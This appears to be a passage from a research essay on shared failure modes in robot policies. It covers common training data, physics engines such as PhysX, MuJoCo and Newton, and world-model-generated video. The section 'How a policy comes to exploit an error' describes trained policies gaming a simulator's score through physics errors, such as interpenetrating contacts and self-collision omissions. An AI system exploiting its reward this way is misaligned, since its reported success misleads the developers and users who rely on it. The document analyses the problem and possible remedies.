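TiPToP wasn't part of the joint-outcome test. If it succeeded in the same scenes as the three policies, difficulty would be the better explanation for the overlap in the policies' outcomes. If it often succeeded where all three failed, there would be stronger evidence that DROID contributed to their shared failures, though TiPToP's depth images and planning method might also explain the difference.

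A learned policy would make a closer comparison. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a good candidate, MolmoBot, which was trained entirely in simulation. In real-world tests of a robot working from a fixed position, it succeeded 79.2% of the time, more than twice as often as π0.5-DROID, the best of the policies compared with it.

π0.5-DROID must have succeeded less than 39.6% of the time and failed more than 60.4%. If both policies faced the same tests, MolmoBot must have succeeded in at least 65% of the cases where π0.5-DROID failed, because its extra successes could only have come from those cases. In that case, most of π0.5-DROID's failures were avoidable with different training, a different architecture or both.

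These tests don't settle the question about clutter. Guru and colleagues used MolmoBot's data-generation procedure to check that their scenes were solvable, but they didn't test MolmoBot itself. If they did, its training in similar simulated scenes could give it an advantage over policies that learned from real images.

MolmoBot's developers limited its training to rigid objects and objects with moving parts, such as drawers, because their simulator couldn't handle cloth and other soft materials well enough. DROID-trained policies struggle with cloth too. Two robots could therefore both fail to fold a towel for different reasons, without sharing any training data.

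### RoboArena's unused records

Existing records from real robots could help answer this question. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven policies on DROID robots at seven universities. Evaluators chose the tasks and scenes, and in each of 612 comparisons they ran all seven policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. That is enough to calculate how often each pair of policies failed together, but the paper reports average performance and rankings and does not analyze joint outcomes.

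The paper does describe weaknesses that the policies had in common. Using tools, handling cloth, aligning objects precisely and following several steps were hard across the board, while simple picking, placing and pushing went better. Some weaknesses depended on how the policy produced its actions:

- Policies that output actions as a sequence of tokens were better at sorting, stacking and following precise instructions.
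- Diffusion-based policies, which refine a whole movement from random noise, did well at smooth motions such as sliding and wiping.
- One policy that used a cruder way of dividing movements into steps often did nothing at all.

All seven had trained on DROID, so these differences are evidence that policies trained on the same recordings can fail on different tasks. But the differences are only broad tendencies, and two policies that both fold towels badly might still fail on different towels.

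Anyone could now do the missing analysis, because RoboArena has published snapshots of its data from August 2025 and February 2026 on Hugging Face. The evaluators scored progress from 0 to 100, so an analyst would have to choose a cut-off for failure or correlate the scores directly. To see whether two policies failed in the same way, the analyst would also have to read the evaluators' comments or watch the videos. Automatic labelling isn't yet a good substitute, since the best AI judge that Guru and colleagues tested agreed with human labels only 52% of the time on average.

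The overlap would be harder to interpret than to calculate because all seven policies learned from DROID and descend from PaliGemma, some directly and others through π0. A weakness shared by every system in an analysis looks like a difficult task, as Jo and colleagues found with OpenAI's models. The records could still show whether the failures of policies that started from π0 overlap more with each other than with those of policies that started directly from PaliGemma.

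Other researchers have reused RoboArena's policies and records without looking for shared failures. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six RoboArena policies on the same 90 sessions to test whether a world model could predict their average success. *AnyRank* (2026) used records for seven policies to rank them with fewer trials.

Some ranking methods hide joint failure because of how they model difficulty. Atreya and colleagues sort comparisons into levels of difficulty and assume that two policies succeed or fail independently within each level. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) gives every test case a difficulty and every policy an overall capability, with adjustments for how well a policy does in each setting. Both approaches are reasonable for ranking, but they would treat a weakness shared by every policy as task difficulty.

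### One set of demonstrations, different failures

Researchers can control more of the training data by fine-tuning several policies on demonstrations they recorded themselves. In *Spa-Bench*, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) did this with 1,200 demonstrations on the SO-101, an inexpensive robot arm. They fully tested three policies: π0.5, MolmoAct2, and GR00T N1.7 with its language model frozen during fine-tuning.

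The researchers deliberately left some combinations out of the training instructions. For example, the demonstrations included instructions about upside-down cups and about a white cup, but never one that asked for the upside-down white cup. Some demonstrations did show a person moving that cup, but their instructions didn't mention its orientation. In testing, the policies had to choose it over an upright white cup. Each policy was tested on the same 50 arrangements for each of six tasks, which were reset by hand from reference photographs. The table gives success rates on the missing combinations.

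| Task | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a given number of objects in a bowl | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Choose by position in a row | 42% | 46% | 54% |
| Place one object left of, right of, in front of or behind another | 78% | 72% | 50% |
| Choose by state, such as upside-down | 34% | 36% | 76% |
| Choose the largest or smallest | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Choose by distance from another object | 54% | 36% | 68% |

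Counting is the clearest case so far of a known gap in the demonstrations followed by every policy failing. All three policies failed all 50 trials, and in 148 of the 150 attempts they didn't move. They succeeded 55–60% of the time on counting combinations that were in the demonstrations. When the researchers tried 20 of the same arrangements with an instruction that named the object to move, the policies succeeded 55–80% of the time, so they could usually make the movement itself.

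The homogenisation ratio for counting is exactly 1, because policies that always fail would fail together even if their failures were independent. Screening for shared blind spots with the ratio alone would therefore miss this one. To confirm the cause, the researchers would still need to add the missing combinations to the demonstrations and see whether the failures disappeared.

On the cup task, GR00T and π0.5 chose correctly in only 35 of their 100 attempts, while guessing between two cups would be right about half the time. They seem to have learned to avoid the missing combination. Whenever a demonstration specified the state of a white cup, the correct cup was one that wasn't upside-down, so favouring such cups would have worked in all of those demonstrations. In nearly all the failures on this task, the policy chose the wrong one of two similar objects, so when both policies failed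 on the same arrangement, they probably made the same mistake.

MolmoAct2 learned from the same demonstrations but largely avoided this mistake. It succeeded on 38 of the 50 arrangements and π0.5 on 18, so MolmoAct2 must have succeeded on at least 20 of the 32 that π0.5 failed. MolmoAct2 was the weakest at placing one object beside another, but GR00T succeeded on at least 14 of the 25 arrangements that MolmoAct2 failed. A household with two robots running different policies would benefit from having the second one, even though both policies learned from the same demonstrations.

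The policies also shared some failures that the researchers hadn't built into the demonstrations. When no cup matched the description, or the row had no object in the requested position, all three acted anyway in every trial. When two objects were close together but in the wrong arrangement, the policies usually stayed still. They succeeded in only 1, 3 and 1 of 20 trials, so all three must have failed together in at least 15. The policies had apparently learned that objects close together meant the task was done.

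But not every regularity in the data became a habit. In every demonstration with a juggling ball, the person put it in the bowl, yet none of the policies defaulted to the bowl when told to place the ball beside something else. A list of what a dataset always or never shows would therefore overstate how many blind spots policies learn from it.

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) fine-tuned four policies on the same 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks. They gave each policy 20 trials per task. Every policy almost always failed the task of putting a pink block on a plate and removing the other blocks.

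| Policy | Average success, four tasks | Success with the pink block | Failures with a state mismatch | Recovery after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 33.75% | 0% | 98% | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 32.5% | 5% | 70% | 3% |
| Wall-X | 51.25% | 0% | 62% | 21% |
| π0.5 | 56.25% | 10% | 46% | 31% |

In a state mismatch, the policy continues as though an earlier step had worked, for instance by moving to the plate after failing to pick up the block. ACT and SmolVLA had nearly the same average success rate, but state mismatches occurred in almost all of ACT's failures and in 70% of SmolVLA's. With the pink block, they occurred in all 20 of ACT's failures but only 5 of π0.5's 18.

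Yu and Qiu correctly conclude that policies with similar scores can fail differently, but the failures also had a lot in common. Unstable grasps and repeated, unproductive movements appeared in more than 90% of every policy's failures. The cheap arm's imprecise motors and loose joints are a likely common cause. The failure labels call for some caution, because Yu and Qiu describe assigning one main cause to each failure but report percentages that add up to well over 100.

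In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) found that policies failed in different ways on a simulated benchmark of ten long tasks. π0 tended to repeat failed grasps, π0-FAST to swing its arm too far, and OpenVLA to stop moving. π0 and π0-FAST are closely related but produce actions differently, which may explain why their failures differ.

These observations describe how the policies fail, not whether they fail on the same attempts. If one robot keeps closing its gripper on air and another freezes, they fail in different ways, but neither brings its owner the mug.

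### What does local fine-tuning change?

A robot maker might remove the blind spots it shares with competitors by fine-tuning a public model on its own recordings, but the evidence for this is indirect. None of these studies fine-tuned two copies of one pretrained policy in different places and tested both on the same cases, which is the comparison needed to measure the effect.

*Spa-Bench* tested three policies that had different pretraining but were fine-tuned on the same local demonstrations. After fine-tuning, all three could do some counting, but all three failed completely on the combinations that the demonstrations left out. A company that supplied one set of kitchen demonstrations to several robot makers could therefore give their robots a common blind spot, even if the makers had started from unrelated models.

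Policies that share both the pretrained model and the local data can still perform differently. Tien-Smith and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 in two ways, once with its language model frozen and once with all its parts trainable. On combinations included in the demonstrations, the frozen version succeeded in 81 of 120 trials and the fully trainable version in 25. The frozen version must have succeeded in at least 56 of the 95 trials that the fully trainable version failed.

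The version with the frozen language model and the fully fine-tuned version also differed in their recordings. The researchers had cut the motionless openings from the frozen version's recordings after finding in early trials that some policies stayed at the starting position. They kept those openings for the fully fine-tuned version, which often failed to start moving. Even how recordings are trimmed may change which failures two robots share.

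Local fine-tuning can also add new blind spots, as it did when π0 learned to follow the camera angle in the real-robot experiment by Xing and colleagues. If firms A and B each introduced this kind of blind spot by fine-tuning on recordings from their own kitchens, their robots would probably fail under different conditions. Robot B would then be a better backup for robot A, although neither robot would have become more reliable.

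The pink-block results are a reason not to blame public data for every joint failure after fine-tuning. ACT, the study's plain imitation-learning baseline, had no vision-language pretraining, yet it did about as badly as the three pretrained policies. Its failures must have come from the local demonstrations, the arm, the task or its own design. The other three may well have failed for some of the same reasons, and if so, changing the public datasets wouldn't have helped them much.

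## Do robots trained in the same simulator share its physical errors?

Robots trained in the same simulator probably share some of its physical errors, but nobody seems to have checked this on physical robots from different makers. Every physics engine simplifies contact, and a policy can come to depend on those simplifications. In one experiment, humanoid policies succeeded 96% of the time in the simulator they were trained in and 4% of the time in another. However, settings, robot files and the maker's own calibration can matter more than the engine, so the simulator's name is a poor guide to which errors a robot has picked up.

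### What a physics engine computes

A simulator moves time forward in small steps. Isaac Gym, the predecessor of NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, uses steps of 1/120 of a second for one robot hand, according to Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 methods for training multi-fingered hands. Each step goes roughly like this:

1. The simulator turns the policy's command into motor torques.
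2. It looks for contacts between objects, usually after replacing their detailed shapes with simpler ones.
3. It calculates the forces at each contact, including friction.
4. It uses those forces to update the speed and position of every object.
5. It generates camera images and other sensor readings for the policy's next decision.

Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, write the speed update as

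M·v_new = M·v_old + (τ − b)·Δt + Jᵀλ

Here M describes the robot's masses, v its joint speeds, τ the motor torques, b the effects of gravity and rotation, and Δt the length of the time step. The last term accounts for contact forces. In it, λ is each contact force multiplied by Δt, and Jᵀ converts the result into an effect on the joints.

Everything except λ is fairly easy to compute. The contact forces should obey three rules:

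- Objects can push each other apart but can't pull, and the push stops once they separate.
- Friction can't exceed μ times the push, where μ is the coefficient of friction. This is Coulomb's law.
- When two surfaces slide, friction acts directly against the sliding.

These rules are hard to satisfy all at once because the forces at a contact and whether it slides depend on each other, and each contact also affects the others. Engines therefore relax some of the rules or stop before reaching an exact answer. Le Lidec and colleagues conclude that every existing method gives up some accuracy, robustness or speed.

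*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews many sources of error besides contact. Most simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid, so a cardboard box doesn't bulge when a gripper squeezes it. Simulated motors typically respond instantly, while real ones lag, have play in their gears and receive commands through filters that the manufacturer may not disclose. Few simulators include the battery, although a drop in its voltage reduces the torque available to the joints. Simulated sensor noise is often a random error of fixed size, but a real depth camera gets less accurate with distance and loses data at the edges of objects.

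### PhysX, MuJoCo and Newton

On a flat surface, the maximum friction should be the same in every direction, so a diagram of the limit is a circle. PhysX approximates this circle with a polygon. The polygon makes the equations linear and easier to solve, as *Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments* (2026) explains, but friction becomes stronger towards the corners. With a square, the version that Le Lidec and colleagues describe, friction can exceed the correct limit by up to 41%. When they simulated a cube sliding straight ahead with this approximation, it drifted to one side.

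MuJoCo uses soft contacts. An object resting on a table sinks into it slightly, by an amount that depends on a stiffness setting. A sliding object does the opposite and floats above the surface, at a height of about

Δt × μ × sliding speed

For a box sliding at 1 metre per second with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a time step of 1 millisecond, the error is 0.4 millimetres. This hardly matters for a box on a table but could matter for a plug entering a socket.

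When simulated objects are perfectly rigid, several different sets of contact forces can produce the same motion. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the solver arrives at one of them. MuJoCo's soft contact avoids this ambiguity because its equations always have exactly one solution. But Le Lidec and colleagues argue that MuJoCo's default softness has no physical justification and serves only to make the calculation easier. The softness also weakens the grip between surfaces that should be stuck, so an object that should stay still may move slightly.

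Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA started Newton, a newer engine, according to *RoboSimStudio* (2026). Its contact errors depend on which of its several solvers the developer picks. The main option is MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors (*Isaac Lab*, 2025). Another is the solver in *Kamino* (2026), designed for mechanisms whose parts form closed loops.

| | PhysX | MuJoCo | Newton |
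|---|---|---|---|
| Friction limit | Polygon | Circle, in the version Le Lidec and colleagues analyse | Depends on the solver |
| How it finds the contact forces | Works through the contacts one at a time, repeatedly | Usually solves for all of them together | Depends on the solver |
| Characteristic error | Friction too strong in some directions, leftover errors when it stops early | Resting objects sink, sliding objects float | MuJoCo's errors, if it runs MuJoCo Warp |

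A firm that uses Isaac Lab with Newton may share more contact errors with a firm that uses MuJoCo than with one that uses Isaac Lab with PhysX. Abuelsamen recommends that researchers report the solver as well as the simulator.

Solving contacts one at a time is fast, but it can fail when a heavy object presses on a light one. When Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000-kilogram cube on a 1-gram cube, methods of this kind reached their iteration limit without finding a valid answer. Abuelsamen argues that grasping is a milder version of this problem, because a heavy hand holds a light object at many points at once. A robot hand is therefore more likely to learn from bad contact forces than a walking robot, which touches the ground at only a few points.

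Docca reports that Isaac Lab 3.0, one of the newest tools, can simulate cables and cloth because it integrates Newton. MolmoBot's developers had to leave cables and cloth, among other materials, out of their training.

### Lifting a box with the wrong friction

Suppose a gripper lifts a 1-kilogram box by pressing on opposite sides with two fingers. Gravity pulls the box down with a force of 9.81 newtons. Each finger presses with force N and can supply at most μN of upward friction, so to hold the box the gripper needs

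2μN ≥ 9.81, or N ≥ 9.81 / (2μ)

If the friction coefficient is 0.8 in the simulator, each finger must press with at least 6.1 newtons. If the real coefficient is 0.4, each must press twice as hard, with at least 12.3 newtons.

A policy trained in this simulator might learn to press with 9.2 newtons, which leaves a 50% margin. On the real box, that force produces only 7.4 newtons of friction. The box accelerates down through the fingers at about 2.5 metres per second squared, slipping 5 centimetres in the first fifth of a second.

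Lifting the box quickly makes this worse. Accelerating it upwards at 2 metres per second squared takes 7.4 newtons from each finger in the simulator and 14.8 in reality.

If firms A and B both train with this box, both robots may drop it, even if the robots have different arms and the firms have never shared a recording. In both cases, the fingers would close in the right place but the box would slide out. But friction depends on both surfaces. If firm B covers its robot's fingers in a rubber that really does give a coefficient of 0.8, only firm A's robot will drop the box.

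### How a policy comes to exploit an error

Reinforcement learning keeps whatever scores well in simulation. The score of a policy π can be split into two parts:

simulated score = real score + simulator error

Both terms on the right depend on what the policy does. Training can't separate them, so it will favour a behaviour whose success is overestimated in simulation over one that works. Suppose an ordinary grip succeeds 90% of the time in both simulation and reality. Another grip presses a fingertip into the corner of the box, where the simulator's soft contact lets the two overlap. If this grip succeeds 98% of the time in simulation and 30% in reality, training will favour it. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can do very well in simulation by exploiting such inaccuracies.

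More training may therefore make the problem worse by giving the policy more chances to find such a behaviour. Developers can discourage it through the reward. Abuelsamen notes that NVIDIA's code for some assembly tasks measures how far objects overlap and reduces the reward as the overlap approaches a millimetre. But none of the 21 methods in the survey for turning an object in the hand penalised overlap in the policy's reward.

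*∇Mimic* (2026) reports a measured example of policies relying on a simulator's omission. InstantTrack, a system that trains humanoids to copy recorded movements, came with settings that let the robot's limbs pass through each other. Its policies scored 0.87 with those settings. When the researchers turned on collisions between the robot's own parts and changed nothing else, the score fell to 0.75. The policies had presumably learned some movements in which an arm or leg passed through another part of the body.

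Policies that two firms train in the same simulator won't necessarily exploit the same error. If the simulator lets fingertips sink into the corner of a box, that may help a robot with narrow fingertips but not one with wide pads. A broader error is easier for many robots to exploit. For example, if the simulator lets a robot's limbs pass through each other, many robots would likely fail in similar ways in the real world, by knocking an arm against the body.

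### Defaults, robot files and shared objects

InstantTrack's released code included its collision setting, so anyone who ran that code unchanged would have trained with the same omission, possibly without knowing it. Abuelsamen found that no paper introducing a physics engine states the engine's default time step, and that the Isaac Lab paper doesn't give the time step or the number of solver repetitions for any task.

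Even a careful reading of a paper doesn't always show how the robot was trained. Abuelsamen compared papers with their released code and found one whose code varied the joint readings over a range four times wider than the paper stated. Another paper described random pushes during training, but the released settings set their strength to zero.

Developers sometimes keep defaults on purpose. In *X-SIM*, Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025) used videos of people moving objects to rebuild real scenes in the ManiSkill simulator. They left the physical properties at their default values "for simplicity". The resulting policies controlled a real Franka arm in five tasks, including placing a mustard bottle and inserting a mug. On average, the policies made 30% more progress than the alternatives tested. A wrong default isn't always a blind spot, since many tasks tolerate considerable error.

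Laboratories that own the same robot also often share its description file, which lists its parts, masses, joints and limits. *∇PO* (2026), for example, used an existing model of the Unitree G1 humanoid made of 31 rigid bodies, with spheres and capsules as its contact shapes. Aljalbout and colleagues note that description files usually leave out wear, manufacturing differences and looseness in the joints. If a foot has the wrong shape in a shared file, every laboratory that trains on that file gets the same error, whichever engine it uses.

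Makers of different robots are less likely to share that file, but they may load the same digital objects or prepare their robot models with the same software. NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse* (2026) describes a tool that transfers a robot's geometry, joints and configuration from design software into Isaac Sim, which the start-up Sensori uses for its Yuri robot. The tool should prevent mistakes made when rebuilding a model by hand, but a fault in it could affect every model it transfers.

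### Moving a policy to another simulator

If a policy depends on one simulator's errors, it should perform worse in a simulator with different errors. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated Unitree G1 that had to copy 14 human movements. An attempt failed if the average distance between the robot's body and its target position ever exceeded half a metre. The researchers matched friction, motor settings and the robot's description across simulators as closely as they could. The table gives success rates.

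| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |

The policies clearly depended on the simulator they were trained in. They transferred poorly between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim, even though both simulators come from NVIDIA and use PhysX. The Isaac Gym policy did better in MuJoCo than in Isaac Sim. Abuelsamen points out that the two NVIDIA products use different versions of PhysX, which handle some shapes differently, so simulators whose engines have the same name evidently can still behave differently.

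Policies trained in different simulators can also fail together. When tested in MuJoCo, the policy trained in Isaac Sim failed 96.4% of the time and the one trained in Genesis failed 87.9%. If both were tested on the same trials, they must have failed together on at least 84% of them. Someone who saw only those failures might wrongly conclude that both were trained in the same simulator.

Training in all three simulators at once raised success in MuJoCo to 56.4%, compared with 3.6% for the policy trained in Isaac Sim and 50.0% for training in Isaac Gym alone. The gain over Isaac Gym amounts to less than one movement out of 14. Combining Isaac Sim and Genesis gave 10.0%, slightly worse than Genesis alone, so most of the benefit in MuJoCo may have come from including Isaac Gym. Training in the simulators one after another helped little and sometimes made policies worse, apparently because later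 training overwrote what they had learned in the earlier simulators.

Lei and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for mixing simulators. If Δ is the largest difference between a simulator's physics and the real world's, a policy's performance can change by at most a constant times Δ when it moves to the real world. They assume that some mixture of the simulators is closer to reality than any single one, which would give the best mixture a lower limit. That assumption is plausible when one engine has too much friction and another too little, but it doesn't hold when all of them leave out the same effect. For example, averaging three engines that treat a cardboard box as rigid won't produce one in which the box bends. Developers also don't know the best mixture in practice, and a lower limit doesn't guarantee better performance.

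In other tests, policies transferred well. *∇Mimic* compared MuJoCo Warp with a new engine called NablaEngine, using the same robot model, collision settings and number of solver iterations. Policies early in training scored up to about 0.01 higher in the engine they had trained in, and the scores of fully trained policies differed by at most 0.001 between engines. By comparison, turning on self-collisions had lowered the scores of InstantTrack's policies by 0.12. However, NablaEngine is built to reproduce MuJoCo's physics, so this mainly shows that policies can transfer well between two implementations of the same physics, not that PhysX and MuJoCo are interchangeable.

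*GBC* (2025) reports that a policy trained in Isaac Sim also controlled a simulated G1 in MuJoCo, and attributes this partly to varying the simulator's settings during training. Such variation may help explain the contrast with the 3.6% in the table, since Lei and colleagues deliberately left it out of their main test.

Many developers try a policy in another simulator before using it on a robot. *RL from Physical Feedback* (2025), for example, trained a policy in Isaac Gym, checked it in MuJoCo and then moved it to a physical humanoid. This check should catch behaviour that works only because of an error in Isaac Gym, but it would miss behaviour that works only because both simulators leave out the same physical effect.

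### Varying the simulator's settings

With domain randomisation, a developer would vary the box's friction between, say, 0.3 and 1.0 during training instead of fixing it at 0.8. A robot trained this way that can't detect how slippery a particular box is must press hard enough to lift the most slippery one, which takes 16.4 newtons per finger. That is more than the 12.3 newtons needed for the real box, so the robot will lift it.

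The randomised range has to include the real value. If the developer varied friction only between 0.6 and 1.0, the policy could learn to press with 8.2 newtons and would still drop the box. Firms that copied this range from a public project would share the failure even though they had all used randomisation.

Training across a wide range of friction values also encourages a policy to be cautious and press harder than it may need to. If the real box caves in at 15 newtons, the policy that presses with 16.4 newtons will crush it, although 12.3 would have been enough. A policy can't learn to avoid this in a simulator with rigid boxes, however widely the developer varies the friction, because no simulated box ever caves in. Randomisation compensates for wrong values only in effects that the engine includes, although practice with varied disturbances may happen to make a policy more tolerant of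 effects that the engine lacks.

Some policies avoid excessive caution by estimating conditions as they act. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one such method, rapid motor adaptation, which trains a policy to infer hidden properties of its surroundings from recent experience. A gripper could hold a box gently at first and press harder if the box began to slip. But it would still have to be trained in a simulator where slipping looks roughly as it does in reality.

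Lei and colleagues compared randomising one simulator's settings with training in several simulators, but only for one movement. Policies trained in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim with randomised settings succeeded 10% of the time in MuJoCo. A policy trained in three simulators succeeded every time. Training in just the two Isaac simulators also gave a 10% success rate, so adding a simulator isn't always better than randomising one.

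Two developers can also get different training from the same randomisation settings. *UniLab* (2026) presents a framework that runs with either of two physics engines. If a task specifies a variation that the chosen engine doesn't support, the software generally skips it and logs the omission. For example, only one of the engines can vary how a robot part's mass is distributed.

### Measuring and correcting

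A developer can also measure the real robot and its surroundings and put the results into the simulator, a process called system identification. Abuelsamen describes a study that ranked several such attempts by how well the simulator matched reality. A policy trained with the best match grasped the object in 8 of 10 trials, while one trained with the worst match grasped it in 0 of 10. The test was small, but it is rare direct evidence that a better physical model leads to better grasping.

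Measurement can mislead if different properties produce the same result. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of pushing a block across a table, where the resistance could come from a heavier block, more friction or both. A 1-kilogram block with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and a 2-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.4 both take about 7.8 newtons to push at a steady speed. But if the fingers have the same friction with the block as the table does, each finger must squeeze with 6.1 newtons to lift the lighter block and 24.5 to lift the heavier one. Two firms that calibrated only by pushing could both choose the wrong explanation, an error they could avoid by weighing the block.

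*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) shows how a firm can use a common simulator without keeping all its errors. The researchers first taught a robot to move in Isaac Lab. They then trained another policy to reproduce those movements in a MuJoCo model that included the robot's closed-loop linkages and that they had checked against the hardware. After they measured the real robot extensively, policies trained in this model worked on it without further training. On a list of companies that use Isaac Lab, this robot would look the same as one trained entirely there.

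Changing a value doesn't help when the engine's equations leave an effect out. For that, developers can train a correction on recordings from the real robot:

corrected next state = simulated next state + learned correction

Aljalbout and colleagues report that researchers have used corrections like this for flexible parts, friction and the air forces on fast drones. This is the only remedy here that can supply physics missing from every available engine. But the correction is reliable only in conditions similar to those in the recordings. If firm A recorded its humanoid only on dry concrete, the correction will be of little use on wet tiles. The firm also needs a real robot before it can begin, which removes some of the convenience of simulation.

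Correcting the simulator with measurements from real robots should make firms' failures less alike, as long as each firm measures its own robot. If every firm downloaded the same public correction, it could introduce a new error that they all share.

### Why walking transfers so well

Robots trained in simulation have been very successful at moving around. Aljalbout and colleagues cite four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and drones that beat human racing champions. Agility trains its Digit robot to balance in NVIDIA's simulators, and Digit already works in warehouses. These results would be hard to explain if errors in physics engines regularly ruined the policies trained in them.

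Part of the explanation is that ordinary walking doesn't depend much on the details of contact. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot using several contact models. The controller was the same each time and planned the robot's steps rather than relying on learned behavior. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of model hardly affected the robot's speed. On bumpy ground with a coefficient of 0.3, the models soon produced different results. Robots from different makers are therefore more likely to share a simulator's errors on a wet ramp than on a dry warehouse floor.

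Transfer from simulation to a real robot gets harder when the robot has to handle objects while it walks. *HuGo* (2026) used an AI model to write control programs for a Unitree G1 and tested them first in simulation. For each of two tasks, the researchers then ran the three most successful programs on the real robot, 15 times each. The best program succeeded 14 times on one task and 10 times on the other. Those results were close to the ones in simulation, but some of the other programs did worse on the real robot.

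All these programs passed their commands to the same learned controller, which moved the robot's joints. That controller followed small changes in walking speed less accurately on the real robot than in simulation. A weakness like this can affect every program that uses the controller, even if the programs have nothing else in common, and comparing the programs' code wouldn't reveal it.

Abuelsamen found that when researchers identified why a simulation-trained hand had failed in reality, the cause was usually in its sensing or motors, not in contact. Often they couldn't identify the cause. DeXtreme, which describes a system for turning a cube in a robot hand, lists four possible causes for the system's weaker results on the real hand, including a faulty thumb, but tests none of them separately. So when two robots trained in the same simulator fail in the same way, the shared physics engine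 may be the wrong place to look first.

### The missing comparison

No study appears to have compared the physical failures of different makers' robots trained in the same simulator. Existing papers can't easily fill the gap because their results are hard to compare, even though 35 of the 113 methods Abuelsamen surveyed used Isaac Gym. Across the whole survey, 98 papers defined success, but no two used the same definition, and only 70 reported how many trials they ran.

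To test this directly, researchers would train each of two robots once in the PhysX physics engine and once in MuJoCo, then have all four policies lift the same real boxes or cross the same wet floors. If the engine causes shared failures, the two robots should fail on more of the same boxes or floors when trained in the same engine than when trained in different ones, after adjusting for each policy's overall failure rate. The researchers would have to keep the digital boxes and friction settings the same in both engines, because differences in those could also change which tasks the robots fail.

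A simulated version would take far fewer resources. Lei and colleagues already have policies trained in three simulators and have tested them on the same 14 movements in a fourth. They would need to add a humanoid from another maker and publish which movements each policy failed.

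## Does training data generated by world models copy one model's errors?

Robots that learn from the same world model's video could pick up the same mistakes, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether they do. World models still get a lot of physics wrong, and policies do worse when developers leave flawed videos in the training data. But generated video has also let robots learn tasks that nobody demonstrated to them, and its errors differ a great deal between generators and even between versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos.

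### From a few recordings to thousands of videos

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, set out the recipe behind NVIDIA's GR00T-Dreams. Suppose firm A has recordings of its robot taking mugs from tidy shelves and wants the robot to cope with crowded ones. It would go through these steps:

1. The firm collects its real demonstrations from the tidy shelves.
2. It fine-tunes a video model on them, so that the model learns how this robot looks and moves. Jang and colleagues adjust only a small set of added weights, to preserve what the model learned from internet video.
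3. It gives the model a photograph of a crowded shelf and an instruction such as "take the mug", and the model generates a video of the robot doing so.
4. Another model estimates the movements that would produce the video.
5. The firm filters out bad examples. DreamGen's basic recipe leaves this step out, but later projects added it.
6. The policy trains on the videos and the estimated movements, either alone or mixed with real demonstrations.

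To recover the movements, DreamGen mainly uses an inverse dynamics model. This takes two frames of video and estimates the actions that got the robot from one to the other:

(o_t, o_{t+H}) → a_{t:t+H}

It then slides forward and repeats. The inverse dynamics model usually learns from the same recordings as the video model, so a movement missing from those recordings may cause errors in both. Generated video also contains no joint readings, so the policy gets zeros instead.

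Most of DreamGen's robot experiments used WAN2.1, an open video model, rather than NVIDIA's Cosmos. Much of the evidence for NVIDIA's pipeline therefore comes from experiments with another developer's model.

The current Cosmos family could take over several of these steps. According to NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), the same architecture can generate video, answer questions about a scene, recover actions from video and control a robot. A firm that used it throughout would be generating and checking its data with one model family. NVIDIA also trained the generator partly on synthetic scenes of robots and physical interactions, so a simulator's errors might reach the generated video too.

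The two-prompt Cosmos workflow of November 2026 comes in five versions, which NVIDIA lists as driving scenarios, edited images for search, videos in varied weather and lighting, rare events, and product defects. In one demonstration, a coding agent turns a single warehouse image into labelled videos of people falling. None of the versions is designed to produce robot actions, so firm A would still have to recover the movements before it could train an arm.

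### Restyling footage or inventing motion

A generator can change how an existing recording looks without changing what the robot does. It might turn a white kitchen into a dark one while the gripper follows the same path to the same mug. If the original recording is real, the gripper's contact with the mug is real too, and the recorded actions still apply. These edits can fill gaps in lighting, backgrounds and surfaces, but they can't teach a robot to reach around a sugar bowl if no recording shows that movement.

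Generating a new motion can fill that gap, but then the physics comes from the generator and the actions from another model, and either could be wrong.

*RoboCurate* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) edited the first image of a scene and generated new motion from it. It also took generated videos that appeared to succeed, restyled them into new scenes and reused their estimated actions. If a generated motion contains a subtle error, restyling its video ten times produces ten more examples of the same error in different scenes.

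### How much does generated data help?

DreamGen tested two policies on real robots, one trained on a handful of demonstrations per task and one that also trained on generated video. The table gives average scores for GR00T N1. Some tasks gave partial credit, such as half a point for picking up a hammer without hitting the nail.

| Robot | A few real demonstrations | The same, plus generated video | All the real demonstrations |
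|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, 4 tasks | 37% | 46% | 69% |
| Franka arm, 3 tasks | 23% | 37% | 57% |
| SO-100 arm, 2 tasks | 21% | 45.5% | 38% |

The full sets contained 100 demonstrations per task for the GR1 and the Franka, and 40 or 50 for the SO-100. On those first two robots, generated video gave only part of the benefit of recording more demonstrations. A diffusion policy's hammering score fell from 35% to 15% with generated video, but with ten attempts per test, the drop could be chance.

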